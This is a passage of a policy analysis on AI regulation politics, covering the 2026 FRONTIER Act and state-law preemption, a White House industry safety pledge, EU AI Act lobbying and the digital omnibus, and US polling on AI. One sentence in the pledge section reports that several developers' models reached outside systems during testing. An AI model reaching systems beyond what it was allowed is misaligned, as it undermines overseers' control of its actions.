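In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that offered companies and safety groups something each wanted. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety plans and undergo outside audits every six months. In return, the draft would place a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies build models.

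Most groups that responded to the bipartisan draft objected to either its audits or its three-year preemption of state AI laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets, while Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action supported the audits but wanted states to keep the lead. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that two union presidents gave the draft "a hard no" and that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a non-starter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements aimed at Trahan. Later that month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the preemption.

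Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought the draft contained the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed. But he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the preemption.

Accounts differed on which state laws the draft would override. The Washington Examiner reported that it would leave California's and Illinois's frontier safety laws alone, but Rep. Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that it would bring those laws and New York's under federal control. Trahan's office is the better authority because she sponsored the draft. In July, her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also named all three states' laws as targets of the successor bill's preemption clause.

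That successor was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. Its changes went in both directions:

| | June draft | July bill | Trahan's November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State law | Three-year freeze on rules about building models | No new state duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits or incident reports | State laws that protect people more would survive |
| Outside checks | Audit every six months | Annual audit for large developers, with continuous assessment of the very largest | More audit and disclosure duties when AI helps build new AI |

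Critics of preemption gained the most. By November the clause no longer gave companies the single set of national rules they wanted, because any state could still pass stricter ones. Industry got less frequent audits for all but the biggest developers. Trahan may have listened to the state legislators and safety groups, but the Democrats' victory on November 3 also gave her much less reason to compromise with Republicans. Obernolte had not accepted her changes by December, and Lau and colleagues relayed a report that she might proceed without him.

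The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but only for a limited time, and the developer could appeal in court. No other federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would benefit any frontier developer, particularly Anthropic, which faced sudden government limits on two of its models in June. That benefit is a reason to investigate whether Anthropic influenced the clause, but it doesn't prove that the company did, and neither the clause nor the summary identifies who asked for it.

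The two leading developers also asked Congress for different things. OpenAI's June blueprint proposed writing the main state safety laws into federal law and then overriding state laws. A federal agency would test models before release but could not block their release, and a company could release a model if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that preemption could take effect before the federal testing system was ready, leaving neither state nor federal rules in force.

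Anthropic wanted Congress to override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict as its own proposals. It also rejected any legal immunity for companies that complied. Yet its framework was weaker on one important question than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary act on the government's own finding of imminent risk. One option in Anthropic's framework would bar an agency from relying on its own assessment and let it act only on failures such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's warning.

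Senator Blackburn had meanwhile released a draft in March that would override state laws only where they conflict with federal ones. The draft includes a children's online safety bill and protection against unauthorised AI copies of a performer's voice or face, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. Two of the groups that had helped defeat the moratorium would receive national protections in partial exchange for preemption.

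By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither proposal. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee and will expire with the current Congress in January unless lawmakers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. According to Keith, all three speakers at the December debate on preemption doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year. If Trahan's version passes, someone will have to decide when a state law is "more protective" than the federal one, and companies could fight each decision in court.

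### The September 2026 pledge

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and make a board committee responsible for ensuring that managers fix any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported.

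Amodei had called on leading developers to slow down, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked for time for safety measures to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, had played down the danger and said each company should take responsibility for its own products. Trump promised that morning not to support "guardrails" or other restrictions, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

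The accord was closest to what Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg wanted. It contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the only concession to those who wanted binding rules was a sentence saying it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Amodei signed, but told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

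The pledge added less than it seemed to for some signatories. California already required large developers to publish their safety plans, and Illinois had passed a law requiring outside audits. Under the pledge, auditors report to the company's board, which is useful if directors are willing to overrule managers but gives the public no way to check the results.

The pledge could have been an attempt to head off legislation. Two weeks earlier, 107 House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards, and Johnson attended the White House meeting. But he had not scheduled a vote before the pledge either, and Trump had long opposed new rules. The companies also had a more immediate need to reassure the public, whether or not Congress was about to act. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic,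 Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing.

### Do safety groups follow the companies?

The table compares positions on the main measures. An empty cell means the position is unknown, not neutral. "Safety groups" refers to the most active ones, such as Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and Americans for Responsible Innovation, though not all of them worked on every measure.

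| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | Andreessen Horowitz | Safety groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Against | Sought weaker terms, then leaned in favour | Against | Against | Against | For |
| SB 53 | Sought another way to comply | For | | | | For |
| RAISE Act | Wanted it to match California | Criticised the first version, backed the law | | | | For the stricter version |
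| 2025 moratorium | Had sought narrower relief | Against | For | For | For | Against |
| December 2025 order | | | | | | Against |
| Illinois SB 315 | For | For | | | Against, through a trade group | For |
| Massachusetts bill | Against | For | | Against | | For |
| June 2026 federal draft | Praised many provisions | Set strict conditions for preemption | | | | For audits, against the freeze |
| September 2026 pledge | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | | Wanted stronger protections |

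Safety groups did not agree with most of the leading companies most of the time, which they would have done if they took the positions those companies want. The clearest match with OpenAI is SB 315, and they never plainly sided with Meta, Google or Andreessen Horowitz. The table may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because reporters write about bills that cause fights and ignore technical changes that everyone accepts.

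Anthropic, by contrast, has agreed with safety groups since 2025 on SB 53, the moratorium, SB 315 and the Massachusetts bill, and it eventually supported the final version of the RAISE Act. The five cases are not independent, because the New York and Illinois laws both build on California's, but the agreement is too consistent to dismiss as coincidence.

The groups don't necessarily take their positions from Anthropic. Three of them sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic still wanted it changed, and New York's campaigners asked for a tougher law than Anthropic would endorse. Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action can't explain the groups' support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws were signed before the company announced the first gift in February 2026. Shared beliefs are a simpler explanation, as are the older personal and financial ties between Anthropic and the movement's donors.

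Both sides have also changed their positions. Safety groups first sought liability and government power to stop dangerous releases, then accepted disclosure laws that companies found easier to tolerate. Anthropic resisted enforcement before harm had occurred in 2024, but by 2026 it was asking Congress for a way to block dangerous models. Anthropic and the groups still disagree, mostly about how much discretion officials should have, how far a federal law may override state laws, and whether a promise without penalties is worth signing.

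## Case history: the European Union's AI Act

Outsiders can follow the lobbying over the European Union's AI Act more closely than most lobbying in Washington. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021. The Council, where the 27 national governments vote, and the elected European Parliament each adopted their own version, and negotiators agreed on a common text in December 2023 after private talks known as trilogues. Researchers can compare these drafts with papers that companies sent to officials, some of which reporters and campaigners obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Senior Commission officials and many members of Parliament (MEPs) also publish lists of their meetings, and organisations report their yearly lobbying costs in a transparency register.

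### Who got the meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held between January and autumn 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil-society groups had 12 and academics had one. Google alone had ten. MEPs registered 277 meetings on AI between January and mid-October, 185 of them (67%) with industry and trade associations and about a tenth with civil society. Industry's share of MEPs' meetings had been 56% from 2019 to 2022.

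The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, so it had a reason to look for a lopsided result, but others can check its count against the published lists. A bigger weakness is that "industry" includes companies with opposing interests, such as developers and the firms that buy their models. The count also doesn't show who asked for each meeting. An official who accepted every request would still meet mostly with companies, because they employ more lobbyists.

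Technology companies now spend €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Like the American totals, these figures are not limited to AI.

### What business wanted

The Commission's public consultation before it proposed the Act drew a more balanced set of participants than its meetings in 2023. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) covers 505 of the 1,216 responses sent between February and June 2020, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. Businesses and their associations sent 201 of the 505, and NGOs, including consumer groups, sent 109. That is less than two to one, compared with seven to one for the 2023 meetings. The two samples differ in many ways, but part of the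 gap probably exists because filling in a questionnaire is much cheaper than keeping a lobbyist in Brussels.

Respondents rated six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important). The researchers averaged the ratings in each set and compared the groups using a statistical model.

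| Group | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than other respondents and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies did not differ detectably from other businesses in their support for strict rules. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Estimated business support for strict rules, based on the model, was about 4.4 in the countries with the weakest sectors and 4.1 in those with the strongest.

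These scores may overstate how much regulation companies would accept. A company can give human oversight a 5 for importance and later oppose the clause that requires it. The consultation also took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release, when few companies knew what duties on general-purpose models might cost them.

### One provision: the duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal put most duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as those in hiring or policing. It did not settle what duties a developer had when others could use its model for any of these purposes. In September 2022, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper on this question. Perrigo (2023) made the paper public the following June in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

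OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. It asked officials to rely on labelling instead of an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if its text or images could pass for human work. It also wanted exemptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check.

The version that Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not contain the amendment. Legislators had also exempted systems that merely assist human decisions, a change that Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now told Perrigo "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The paper is good evidence that OpenAI sought lighter rules in Brussels, eight months before Sam Altman asked US senators for a licensing agency. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI caused the changes, because Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments and the conservative MEP Axel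 Voss thought the stricter approach would catch many harmless activities.

Whether Parliament's text was a victory for the companies also depends on what it is compared with. The June 2023 text was weaker than the March proposal by Parliament's lead negotiators, which would have treated any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. But it was stricter on developers than the Commission's original proposal, because it added duties for "foundation models", including risk assessments and disclosure of copyrighted training material.

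The strongest opposition to those duties came from governments. Mistral, a French start-up founded in May 2023, had raised €105 million within four weeks and had a staff of 18. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised the company from its founding and led its lobbying. He wrote that the provisions would in effect ban European language models. Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha, with funding from SAP and Bosch (Fortune, 2023).

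In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without penalties (Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023). Developers would also have to produce "model cards" explaining how each model works (ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*). Under this plan, the Act's strict rules could have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, its underlying model.

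France, Germany and Italy needed only one more government to block the law. A law normally needs the support of countries with at least 65% of the EU's population, and any group that blocks it must include at least four countries. Together, the three have about 47% of the population. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the proposal.

No published document shows that the French government took its position from Mistral, and it could have wanted a domestic AI industry without being lobbied. The plan might not have helped most European companies. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group critical of monopolies, expected them mainly to build applications on American models. If he was right, lighter duties on models would have left more of the burden with European firms and less with OpenAI and Google.

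The final Act kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models and publish a summary of the training content, though openly released models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The table compares the final text with what companies and governments had asked for.

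| Request | Who made it | Did the final Act grant it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Yes |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly; developers can do the required testing themselves |
| Report energy efficiency, not environmental impact | Microsoft | Partly; developers must document energy use |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | No, though a summary is enough |
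| Limit transparency rules to images, audio and video | Microsoft | No, they also cover chatbots and some text |
| No separate tier for the most advanced models | Google | No |
| Codes of conduct with no penalties at first | France, Germany, Italy | Partly; the duties are binding, but fines could begin only a year after them |

The companies got more of what they wanted on who checks a model than on what developers must disclose. The rows differ in importance and omit many of the companies' other requests, so counting wins would not give a success rate. Still, Corporate Europe Observatory was too pessimistic when it wrote, shortly before the final deal, that Big Tech had largely prevented the needed requirements for foundation models.

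France may have secured terms that helped Mistral. The threshold for systemic risk was probably too high to cover any model the company had released by then, and Mistral released several models openly.

The tier for advanced models also bears on the charge that AI safety advocates serve the leading companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, like AlgorithmWatch, thought that talk of existential risk helped those companies. But the duties closest to safety advocates' concerns fall mainly on the same companies. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, estimated that the top tier would cover about ten providers, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier, while Microsoft had wanted the law to cover only the most capable models just days earlier.

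### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that in early 2025 Meta sent officials a confidential paper calling the code's second draft "regulatory overreach". According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, the Observatory and the German group LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting.

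Safety advocates had access too. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who campaigns for stronger safeguards, chaired one of the groups that wrote the code, and Muehlhauser says others worked on it behind the scenes. Anyone who counts a company's participation in the drafting as evidence of influence should also count the safety advocates' participation.

The Commission published the final code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, although it still has to obey the Act. The code calls for outside evaluation of some of the riskiest models, a measure Microsoft had wanted to keep out of the law but accepted by signing. Mistral's signature suggests that it found the final duties acceptable.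 For smaller models, these were lighter than the duties Cédric O had attacked.

### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying and loosening parts of the Act through a package called the digital omnibus. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the high-risk rules took effect, and that the proposal was "not about backing down", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. In January 2026 the same two campaign groups published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which matches articles of the omnibus with requests from large technology companies.

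Virkkunen's explanation is credible for the delay. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that Joerg Heidrich, a German technology lawyer, thought the original August 2026 deadline was practically impossible to meet. One participant in the standards work had told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominated that work. The companies would have created the reason for the delay if they had slowed the standards on purpose, but nobody has shown that they did.

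The dispute over industrial AI shows influence more clearly. At a trade fair in April 2026, Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, said that most of the company's €1 billion investment in industrial AI would go to the United States because of Europe's regulatory burden (The Star, *Siemens warns EU over restrictive rules*, 2026). At the same fair, Chancellor Friedrich Merz promised to try to exempt industrial AI from what he called a regulatory "straightjacket" (Reuters). Germany wanted to regulate AI in products such as machines, medical devices and toys through existing product laws, and argued that companies otherwise faced duplicate duties.

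Six governments replied that this would be deregulation, not simplification, and four more supported them, according to tportal's *Njemačka želi ublažiti AI pravila u EU-u, deset država upozorava na deregulaciju*. Those ten countries have about 29% of the EU's population, too little to block a law by themselves. The Netherlands was one of the six, although the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML had joined Siemens in calling for machinery to be excluded, according to a news report republished by the Business and Human Rights Centre.

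Talks collapsed in late April after about twelve hours, partly over industrial AI (*Trilog-Verhandlungen über gelockerte KI-Regeln gescheitert*). Negotiators reached a deal in May, and the Council gave final approval on June 29. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new law:

- delays the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027;
- delays those for high-risk AI built into products to August 2028;
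- exempts machinery from direct application of the Act, while letting the Commission add AI safety requirements under machinery law;
- lets the Commission limit the Act's application to medical devices, toys and some other products where their own laws contain similar AI requirements;
- bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material.

Germany therefore got the exemption it wanted for machinery but not for the other products. Negotiators also restored a safeguard that requires companies to register systems they have themselves decided are not high-risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

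Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). Several groups on the right and in the centre complained that it did not go far enough, while the Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", as Agence Europe reported. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) called the changes more cosmetic than real and thought the EU had only gained time.

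For machinery, the public record connects Siemens's demand, a head of government's promise and a changed clause. This does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, because removing duplicate paperwork could benefit the public as well as Siemens. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) gives the example of a forklift whose AI-controlled brake fails to recognise a person. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards for such machines into machinery law. Until it does, nobody can tell whether workers have lost protection permanently or temporarily.

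The omnibus left the duties on general-purpose models largely intact, so OpenAI and Google probably gained less from it than Siemens did. They may gain more from its other half, which covers data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that national governments agreed in October 2026 on a position that would make it easier to train AI on personal data. Parliament still has to agree to any final text.

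### Influence without campaign money

Mistral and Siemens each won a government's support without needing a super PAC. Mistral gave France the hope of a domestic rival to OpenAI, and Siemens could remind Germany that it might invest elsewhere. Ministers can want a national champion and jobs whether or not they receive donations, and lobbying totals do not measure the influence of a threat to invest abroad. Studies of American AI policy based mainly on spending could miss this kind of influence.

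Government support was not enough to get either company's allies everything they wanted, because Parliament and other governments also had to agree. But it gave a concentrated interest direct access to the negotiations. Senator Marsha Blackburn gave Nashville's musicians similar access during the fight over the moratorium, though she had one of 100 Senate votes, while Germany's vote in the Council represents nearly a fifth of the EU's population.

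## What surveys, exit polls and experiments show about public concern

If Culpepper is right that business loses influence once voters care about an issue, public opinion should limit what AI companies can achieve. But a voter can think AI is harmful, want strict rules for it, and still choose a senator because of the price of groceries. Polls measure perceived harm, support for regulation and voting priorities with separate questions, and a high number on one is not evidence of a high number on another.

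### What Americans think of AI

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

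That month ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of adults thought AI was bad for society and 42% thought it was good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Adults split almost evenly on how AI affected them personally, with 50% saying it was good and 49% saying it was bad. Some people evidently think AI is bad for society but not for them, which gives them little personal reason to spend time or money opposing it.

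Midterm voters were more negative. Two-thirds said in NBC's November exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. The share was probably higher partly because the electorate favoured Democrats, who are more negative about AI than Republicans.

Small differences in a poll question can affect the results more than a change in opinion does. In early March 2026, NBC found that 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively, according to The Washington Times (2026). Seven weeks later, Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported 43% and 54%. NBC's results left 28% of voters neutral or unsure and Fox's left only 3%, so the favourable figure was probably higher because Fox's question pushed undecided people to pick a side, not because AI had become more popular.

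### Which rules they favour

About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Around half gave that rating to promoting innovation. Respondents can rate every goal as important, so asking them to choose between goals gives a clearer picture of their priorities. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that when 1,002 registered voters were asked in May 2026 which should come first, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose innovation.

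Few people want to stop AI altogether. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that most preferred to slow it down. Yet most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, so safety groups and companies can both find support in the same poll. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported on a December 2025 poll that made voters choose between caution and speed. Eight in ten preferred a careful approach, and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. But "careful" is an attractive word, and the question did not mention the possible drawbacks of being careful.

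Opinion on preemption is much less clear, and sponsored polls are a poor guide to it. TechNet (2025), a technology trade group, reported that 68% of voters thought state and local authorities might lack the knowledge to find security flaws in AI and should not set security standards for it. This combines two questions, so someone who doubts the states' expertise but still wants them to act has no good answer. A month later, the advocacy group Demand Progress found that 56% of Democrats and 62% of independents wanted Democratic leaders to block Republican efforts to stop states regulating AI, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Respondents could see from the wording which party was on which side. Fox's December poll, which neither side sponsored, found voters divided over who should oversee AI: 28% chose the technology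 industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress.

The best evidence on how people weigh different rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, with at least 2,000 in each. They first asked people to rate their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 to 7. Support was strong in every country and highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States.

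They then ran a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of imaginary plans with randomly chosen features and asks which plan they prefer. Each plan aimed at either innovation or safety, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and worked either nationally or internationally. Randomizing the features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices. People chose plans aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and plans aimed at innovation 44%, a 12-point gap. The gap between government and company control was only about 3 points.

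| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or company control? |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Germany, US | Safety, most strongly | Government |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference |
| China | Leaned towards safety, but not significantly | Government |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, with its emphasis on innovation and the market, conflicts with what Americans want. Their results support this on safety. The public's preference is weaker on self-regulation, and people across the seven countries had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace. Respondents rated even the less popular kinds of plan above the scale's midpoint. Many people would apparently accept several kinds of regulation, so lobbyists have a lot of room to influence the details.

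People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them cared more about safety, while left-right ideology made no difference. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trusting technology firms and opposing regulation, but Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, found one in a 2023 American survey. They asked about slowing or banning advanced AI, which people who trust the companies may oppose more strongly than they oppose "regulation" in general.

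### How much AI affects votes

In NBC's exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, for a total of 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). In an NBC poll in October, only 3% had called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Few voters can have changed their minds that quickly, so most of the gap must come from the difference between the two questions.

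News outlets also describe the exit-poll question differently. Nazzaro and Frazin refer to data centres, while The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* refers to "AI and data centers". If voters were thinking mostly about data-centre construction and power bills, the 56% figure is weak evidence that they would punish a senator for opposing safety tests.

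Other pollsters asked about importance in different ways. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) had registered voters rate 16 issues separately. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) used maxdiff, in which people compare issues from a series of short lists and the pollster combines their choices into a ranking. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words.

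| Poll | What voters had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Rate data centres as a factor in their vote | 56% crucial or major |
| Pew, October 2026 | Rate each of 16 issues | AI very important to 44%, 11th of 16 |
| NBC, October 2026 | Choose the most important issue | AI data centres, 3% |
| Blue Rose, early 2026 | Compare issues with one another | AI 30th of 40 |
| Napolitan, February 2026 | Answer in their own words | AI not among the ten named categories |

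A prompted question reminds people of an issue they might not have thought of, and lets them call any number of issues important. Pew's 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called

823 ÷ 100 ≈ 8.2

issues very important. AI's 44% was below the average for an issue on the list, which was 51%. The exit polls have the same weakness. About nine in ten voters said government corruption was a major factor in their vote, and about as many said so of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). Data centres were well behind both.

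Open questions can understate an issue, because people give only the first answer that comes to mind. A voter angry about an electricity bill will probably say "the economy", and Reason points out that electricity prices are voters' main worry about data centres. Napolitan's February survey also preceded much of the backlash. But the economy still topped the list of issues in Gallup's October poll, followed by healthcare and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

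Even 3% of voters can decide a close race. If they voted three to one for one candidate instead of splitting evenly, they would shift the margin by 1.5 points. Blue Rose found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, though from a low base.

It is uncertain whether opposition to data centres helped Democrats. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed local data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%. The link remained after accounting for party, ideology and demographics, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). But some people may have turned against data centres because their candidate had. Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. This may be because struggling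 candidates were quicker to use a popular issue, or because Republicans reduced its effect by changing their own positions.

Politicians largely did not anticipate this public concern. Only 6% of the senior congressional staff surveyed in spring 2026 for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. Lobbyists who met those staff members that spring were therefore mostly talking to people who did not expect voters to punish politicians over AI.

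### Did a campaign manufacture the worry?

In 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up 13 points since 2021, according to Daily Kos' *Where do people fit into an AI future?* (2025). Pew's surveys in between show that nearly all of the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023. ChatGPT was released just before this period, and the open letter on a six-month pause and the statement on extinction risk appeared during it. The timing is therefore consistent both with David Sacks's claim that rich effective altruists produced Americans' distrust of AI and with the explanation that ChatGPT's release did, though the heads of three leading AI companies also signed the extinction statement.

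Sacks's claim fits later years less well. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety between 2024 and 2025, but Pew's figure in 2025 was no higher than in 2023. Coefficient planned another large increase for 2026, and Public First Action was also raising money that year. Yet Americans' broader views of AI remained stable between a survey in February and March and another in June and July, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, so they could have missed a small change. Much of the money also went to research, which would hardly affect a poll within months.

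Fox did find a slower increase. The share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by 7 points in the two years to December 2025, to 63%. It rose by 13 points among voters under 30, who were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI at least monthly. Young voters' own experience with AI could explain the change, but they probably also see more of the influencers whom safety groups have worked with. The surveys didn't record which messages people had seen, so they can't separate the two explanations.

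The harms people name are better evidence. In the ABC, Post and Ipsos poll, more people worried about other risks than about extinction, the safety movement's most distinctive warning.

| Possible result of AI's growth | Adults who saw a high risk |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Loss of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
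| Human extinction | 33% |

A third of adults is still a large share for such an extreme danger, and safety campaigns may well have increased it. Wording matters here too. In a poll of Iowa, Michigan and Ohio that Guardrails Alliance's advocacy arm co-sponsored, 60% to 65% agreed that AI "could eventually pose a risk" to human survival (Common Dreams, *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, 2026). Agreeing that something could eventually happen takes much less worry than rating it a high risk.

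People can fear losing jobs to AI without being influenced by a campaign about extinction. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025, 71% worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently and 61% worried about its electricity use, according to Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited*. The most common worry, at 77%, was political chaos, for example from faked videos. But 67% also feared that AI would have uncontrollable consequences, which is much closer to the safety movement's message. Matthew Adelstein's reply to Sacks, that most people's fears about AI are not "the ones the billionaires talk about", is therefore mostly right but oversimplified.

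Sacks also cited China, where 83% of people see more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States, Roytburg reported. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money". But the two countries differ in many other ways, including economic growth, government control of the media and how safe people feel criticising a national priority. Lundgren and Tallberg's survey also weakens his argument. Germans preferred safety over innovation about as strongly as Americans did, even though most of the donors Sacks blames have concentrated on the United States and Britain. Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation, which suggests that people can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it.

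### What experiments have tested

To find out whether a message changes opinion, researchers need to show it to a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who did not see it. Bullock and colleagues cite one such experiment, by Heinrich and Witko in 2024, in which describing AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation, but only among people who knew more about technology. This is evidence that a message can create some support for regulation, although the message tested was about jobs rather than extinction.

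Political groups also test messages to decide which to use. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* compared two replies to the argument that America needs data centres to compete with countries like China. A reply that called for protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share scored net +44, while one that called for slowing or stopping construction scored net +4. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned firm, but the result does not particularly help campaigners who want moratoriums. The test also measures immediate reactions and does not show whether they last.

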